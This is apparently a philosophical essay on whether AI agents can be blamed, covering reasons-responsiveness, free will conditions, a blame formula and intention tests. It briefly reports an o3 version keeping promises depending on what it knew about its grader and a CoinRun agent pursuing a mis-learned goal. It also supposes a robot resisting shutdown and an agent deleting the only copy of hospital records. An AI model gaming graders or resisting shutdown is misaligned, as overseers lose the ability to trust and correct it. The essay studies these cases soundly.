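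On this theory, the mechanism must respond to reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) explains that the weak version of this requirement is met if, in at least one possible situation, the mechanism would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and the agent would act on it. This is easy to satisfy. A killer who would have stopped for a million pounds, but not for any plea from the victim, is weakly responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also required that the agent recognise an understandable pattern of reasons, some of them moral, and that the mechanism be the agent's own. *Against Coercion* holds that the weak version is sufficient and that current language models arguably show some responsiveness.

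An experimenter can test for this without finding deliberation. Suppose the user asks the software agent to free some disk space, and the experimenter varies the contents of the largest folder:

- duplicates of files stored elsewhere
- the only copy of someone's holiday photos
- the only copy of the patient records
- the only copy of some old records, with a valid order to destroy them

An agent that deletes duplicates and old records, but stops to ask about photos and patient records, is responding to reasons in a way people can understand. Renaming a folder shouldn't change what the agent does. A set of stored rules could produce the same pattern without comparing options. That need not matter on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because people can also be responsible for what they do out of habit.

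An experimenter may still have to look inside the system to learn which mechanism is responding. Suppose the agent would delete any file, but a separate filter blocks every command that contains the word "patient". The agent and filter together respond to one kind of reason, but the mechanism that deletes files does not. The theory has no precise rule for deciding whether the filter counts as part of the mechanism, so that is a matter of judgment.

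It also matters which reasons a system responds to. In the promise-keeping experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, whether one version of o3 kept its promise depended mostly on what it had learned about its grader. The model was responding to what the grader wanted, not to the promise. A person who kept promises only out of self-interest would still be responsible for breaking them, and we would probably think worse of that person for it.

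### Free will in a chess engine

If a comparison isn't necessary for responsibility, it might still be sufficient. List gives three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** the system can act in a goal-directed way, based on states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action it could take.
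- **Causal control:** those states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A chess engine that searches a tree of moves seems to meet all three conditions. Its representation of the board works like a belief, and the function that scores positions works like a desire. It can choose among legal moves, at least at the level of description that List thinks is relevant to agency. Changing a move's score may change which move the engine plays.

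List still denies the chess program free will, because a mapping from each position to the next would describe it just as well. He admits in a footnote that this may not eliminate choice from the description if we need the scoring function to define the mapping. We almost certainly do need it for a real chess engine, because nobody could write out the mapping position by position. The only practical way to define the mapping is to say that the engine plays the move that scores best.

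List also allows that a system might have free will if it is too complex for anyone to explain in practice without mentioning its goals. Nobody can explain Leela's moves by going through its network's weights one by one, whereas a programmer can read the code of an older engine line by line. Leela might therefore have free will when the older engine doesn't, even though both only play chess.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, applies the same three conditions more generously. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone called Spitenik. He concludes that both meet the conditions, because we can't understand them or predict what they will do without assuming that they have free will.

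By that argument, a chess engine has free will too. A human opponent can't predict its next move by calculating everything it calculates, and does better to ask which move would help it most. An engineer could predict the move by running a copy of the engine, but could do much the same with a copy of Voyager and its surroundings. Martela might accept this conclusion. If not, he needs a further reason to treat Voyager differently.

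Neither List nor Martela thinks that free will is sufficient for responsibility, and the chess engine illustrates why. Suppose a gambler bets his house on a game and loses it when the engine takes his queen. The engine compared a huge number of options and acted on the result, but its predictions didn't include the house, so it couldn't have spared him for his own sake. Similarly, if the software agent chose the hospital's folder over another because it was larger, it deliberated about disk space, not patients. To blame a system for a harm because it deliberated, we would have to show that it predicted the harm.

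*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes stricter conditions from List and Philip Pettit's book about groups such as companies. A responsible agent must face a choice between doing something good and something bad, be able to judge the options in those terms, and have the control to choose between them. The chess engine controls its moves, and in the gambler's game something important depends on them, but it can't make that judgment. Dai thinks other AI systems may lack the control, because a system might correctly judge that one action is better and still be unable to take it.

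### Goals and commitments of its own

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can't be responsible because their goals belong to other people. Popa's main example is software that monitors people's mental health. When its information is ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user to get help. It can learn to recognise new warning signs and set its own sub-goals, but these serve a goal its designers chose. If the software wrongly concludes that a user has recovered, and the user falls ill again, Popa traces responsibility to the designers and programmers, and possibly to the clinicians who considered the software suitable for that patient and the institutions that approved it.

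This explains well why those people are responsible, but it doesn't show that the software isn't. A nurse who follows hospital policy also serves a goal someone else chose, and we can still blame the nurse for being careless. Popa could reply that the nurse has adopted the goal and can give it up.

Training also doesn't always produce the goal the designers intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the agent, the agent continued to the end of the level anyway, so it wasn't pursuing its designers' goal of getting the coin. Popa treats similar failures as a reason to improve the design, which is sensible but doesn't settle whose goal the agent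 was pursuing. But a goal that arises by accident in training may not be the agent's own in the sense that matters for blame, because the agent never adopted it and may be unable to question it.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that responsible agents must be able to treat their actions as their own, commit to them and answer for them. Lying to a friend involves this kind of commitment, unlike knocking over a vase during a seizure. Language models produce words by sampling from a set of probabilities. Keshet argues that generating several answers and selecting one doesn't change this, because the selection depends on likelihood, on how well the answers agree or on an outside score, and never on the model recognising that one answer has better reasons behind it.

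That seems right about a system that gives whichever of ten answers comes up most often, but less convincing about everything language models do. Sampling is only the last step, and a representation of an action's consequences could have raised that action's probability beforehand. List quotes Dennett's remark that people consist entirely of "mindless robots", meaning their cells, so a system can have a capacity that its parts lack. One could test a model for commitment by asking it to promise something and then making the promise inconvenient to keep. If the model breaks the promise, one could also check whether it admits this and behaves differently next time.

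### Moral understanding

List thinks great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought, so they are not responsible for what they do. The doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) argues that existing AI systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence they would need. They lack moral understanding and do not respond properly to moral reasons. A system could give the right answer to a moral question without grasping why it is right.

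*Artificial Persons* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that leading language models already show considerable competence with moral and social norms, though perhaps not yet enough. It also points out that researchers can intervene on a model's internal activity. If these interventions can show that a model isn't acting for a certain reason, they should also be able to show when it is.

For example, an experimenter could look for the software agent's representation of the harm to patients and suppress it. If the agent then deletes the records, the harm was probably its reason for holding back. If it still stops to ask, it may just have a rule about large folders. This test repeats the control condition with a prediction about harm. A positive result would not prove that the agent understands why harm matters, but people rarely require such proof before blaming other adults.

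### Consciousness

Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require phenomenal consciousness, which means having subjective experiences, though many people would say that no AI system can be responsible because none is conscious. Semler imagines TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and interacts with people, but whose inner workings scientists don't yet understand. We would want to know whether TJ is a moral agent before letting TJ roam free, but people's intuitions about such a strange creature might differ. Semler therefore proposes looking for the relevant capacities instead. On this approach, AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but Semler argues that existing ones are not, because they lack mental states and so can't act intentionally.

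Semler also distinguishes between agents whose actions can be morally wrong and agents who are responsible for their actions. An AI system might be only the first kind of agent, and so do something wrong without being responsible for it.

List similarly thinks a system could have free will without being conscious, and he compares AI systems with companies. A company has no experiences of its own, as far as anyone knows, but people blame it when it pollutes a river. A critic could answer that companies consist of conscious people, who can feel ashamed of what they did together. Semler accepts that consciousness matters in another way, because a moral agent without it couldn't play certain roles in the moral community. One such role might be making a sincere apology.

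### Someone to punish

The philosopher P. F. Strawson connected responsibility to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which people direct at each other but not at the weather. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a recent argument, based partly on Strawson's work, that language models can't be accountable because they lack moral agency.

Holding a machine responsible also raises a practical problem, because punishing it wouldn't help much. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* mentions "retribution gaps", in which a machine has caused serious harm and people badly want to punish someone, but there may be no appropriate human to punish. If a court fined a software agent instead, its owner would have to pay. Deleting the agent might not deprive it of anything it values, and other copies could still be running. Retraining it might prevent another accident, but that would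 be a repair, like recalibrating a faulty thermostat.

One reply is that we can blame people we can't punish, such as the dead. Another is that the law lets companies own property and pay fines, so it could do the same for AI systems. But someone would have to put money in the software agent's account, and that person would bear the cost of the fine. Such legal liability might help compensate victims, but it wouldn't show that the agent deserved blame.

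### A formula for blame

People also disagree about how much blame someone deserves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure this by comparing what an agent did with each other action it could have taken. They first calculate how much more likely the chosen action made the harm, and then reduce the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame = (chance of harm under chosen action − chance of harm under alternative) × (*N* − extra cost of alternative) / *N*

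If either the difference in harm or the extra cost is negative, it counts as zero. *N* is any number greater than the cost of every available action. The larger *N* is, the less a high cost excuses the agent. An agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

Suppose someone could pull a lever. If they don't, six people will die. If they do, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, someone who doesn't pull it has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five. Sacrifice matters more in another example, where Bob could save Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob's choice determines whether Tom lives, but few people would blame Bob for saving himself.

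Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that deleting the hospital's folder will destroy the only copy of the records. Asking the user first would reduce the chance to 0.05, at a cost of 2 for the delay. Copying the folder first would reduce it to 0, at a cost of 6. If deleting the folder immediately costs nothing and *N* is 10, the values are:

Compared with asking: (0.3 − 0.05) × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.20

Compared with copying: (0.3 − 0) × (10 − 6)/10 = 0.12

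The agent's degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0.20. If *N* is 100, the values rise to 0.245 and 0.282, so its worst failure is now not copying the folder. The formula doesn't determine *N*, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice is partly subjective.

The result doesn't depend on whether the agent compared its options. The calculation includes every action the agent could have taken, so an agent that never thought of asking gets 0.20, just like one that considered asking and decided not to. This seems right, because an agent could otherwise avoid all blame by not considering its options.

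The chance of harm also doesn't have to be the agent's own estimate. For the drunk driver and the doctor who ignored the warning, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use a more reasonable estimate than the person's own. Similarly, if the software agent was certain that a backup existed, we could still use 0.3. But we can't use the formula to decide whether the agent is a proper target of blame, because we could also use it to calculate a degree of blameworthiness for a faulty thermostat that lets the pipes freeze.

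### What the agent was trying to do

The formula also leaves out intention. In a standard trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to save five people, knowing that this will kill one other person. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that whoever pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the death by their measure, even though they did not intend it.

Ward and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an agent intended an outcome. Roughly, it did if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 3, and he doesn't care about the car. The fire is then worth 7 to him and doing nothing is worth 0.

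If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is better than the 7 he gets from starting the fire. He wouldn't start it, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would happen. The law sometimes counts nearly certain side effects as intended too, which is called indirect intent, but Ward and colleagues leave this out of their definition.

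Their definition also covers intermediate steps toward a goal. If a robot resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee, it intends to stay on. The definition fixes a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, under which an agent can intend an outcome that it can't influence. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommendation algorithm that benefits when users leave the app running. The algorithm does best when a user falls asleep with the app open, so on the earlier account it intends the user to "watch" while asleep, although it can't make anyone fall asleep.

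Investigators usually can't read an AI system's values directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. They guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. When a user told GPT-4, a model from 2023, that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised them to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

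The behavioural version can misidentify what a system intends. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives, but it is more likely that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and original versions agree if the system always does the best thing for its goals and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, conditions that GPT-4 didn't fully meet.

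The original definition doesn't require the agent to deliberate. Even if Bob set the fire on impulse, the calculation about the insurance would give the same result. Evidence of deliberation is still useful because it can show whether a system predicted an outcome and whether that prediction counted for or against the action.

### Dividing the blame

Tollon describes the philosopher Deborah Johnson's view that a computer system's behaviour involves three kinds of intentionality: the designer's, the system's and the user's. Finding out how the software agent came to delete the records can help divide the blame between its developer and its user, even if the agent deserves none.

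Suppose first that the agent never represented the possibility that the folder was the only copy. Investigators should then consider the people who could have prevented the accident. If the developer could have made the agent ask before deleting anything, at a cost of 1, the developer's degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. If the user could have backed up the records at a cost of 4, the user's degree is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. These degrees don't have to add up to 1 because they aren't shares of a total. Both figures apply only if the developer and the user should have known about the risk. If the developer had advertised that the agent never deletes the only copy of a file, the user's figure should be much lower.

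Even if the agent predicted the loss and went ahead anyway, its developer may not have foreseen it. Investigators would need to find out why the agent gave the loss so little weight. They could rerun the agent without the user's instruction to finish by noon whatever happens. If it then stops to ask, the user's instruction made the difference, though the developer might still be at fault for letting such an instruction override the agent's caution. If it deletes the records under any reasonable instruction, the problem more likely lies in how the developer built or trained it. If the developer's own tests had already revealed the problem, releasing the agent was reckless, which is usually worse than negligent.

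The agent might also have been trying to destroy the records. To check, investigators could tell it that someone else is about to erase them and see whether it leaves the folder alone. If it does, they should look for a person who wanted the records gone, or a goal the agent picked up in training. The agent's written reasons are weaker evidence, because it may have produced them to justify a choice it had already made.

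Whatever investigators find, each person may say that they expected someone else to check. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem among fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. If each fisherman has good reason to believe that the others will overfish, his degree of blameworthiness is low, because fishing less would hardly have changed the result. The group's degree of blameworthiness, however, is close to 1, because together they could have saved the fish. The developer, the user and the hospital's managers could all escape serious blame in the same way, even though together they could easily have kept the records safe.

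An agent that deliberates gives the people and institutions involved another party to blame. Aalto University suggests in its account of Martela's work that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent itself as people give AI more power and freedom. Keshet leaves all the responsibility with the people and institutions. Even if some of it moved to the hospital's agent, investigators would still have to question the developer, and evidence that the agent had weighed the loss would give them more to ask about.
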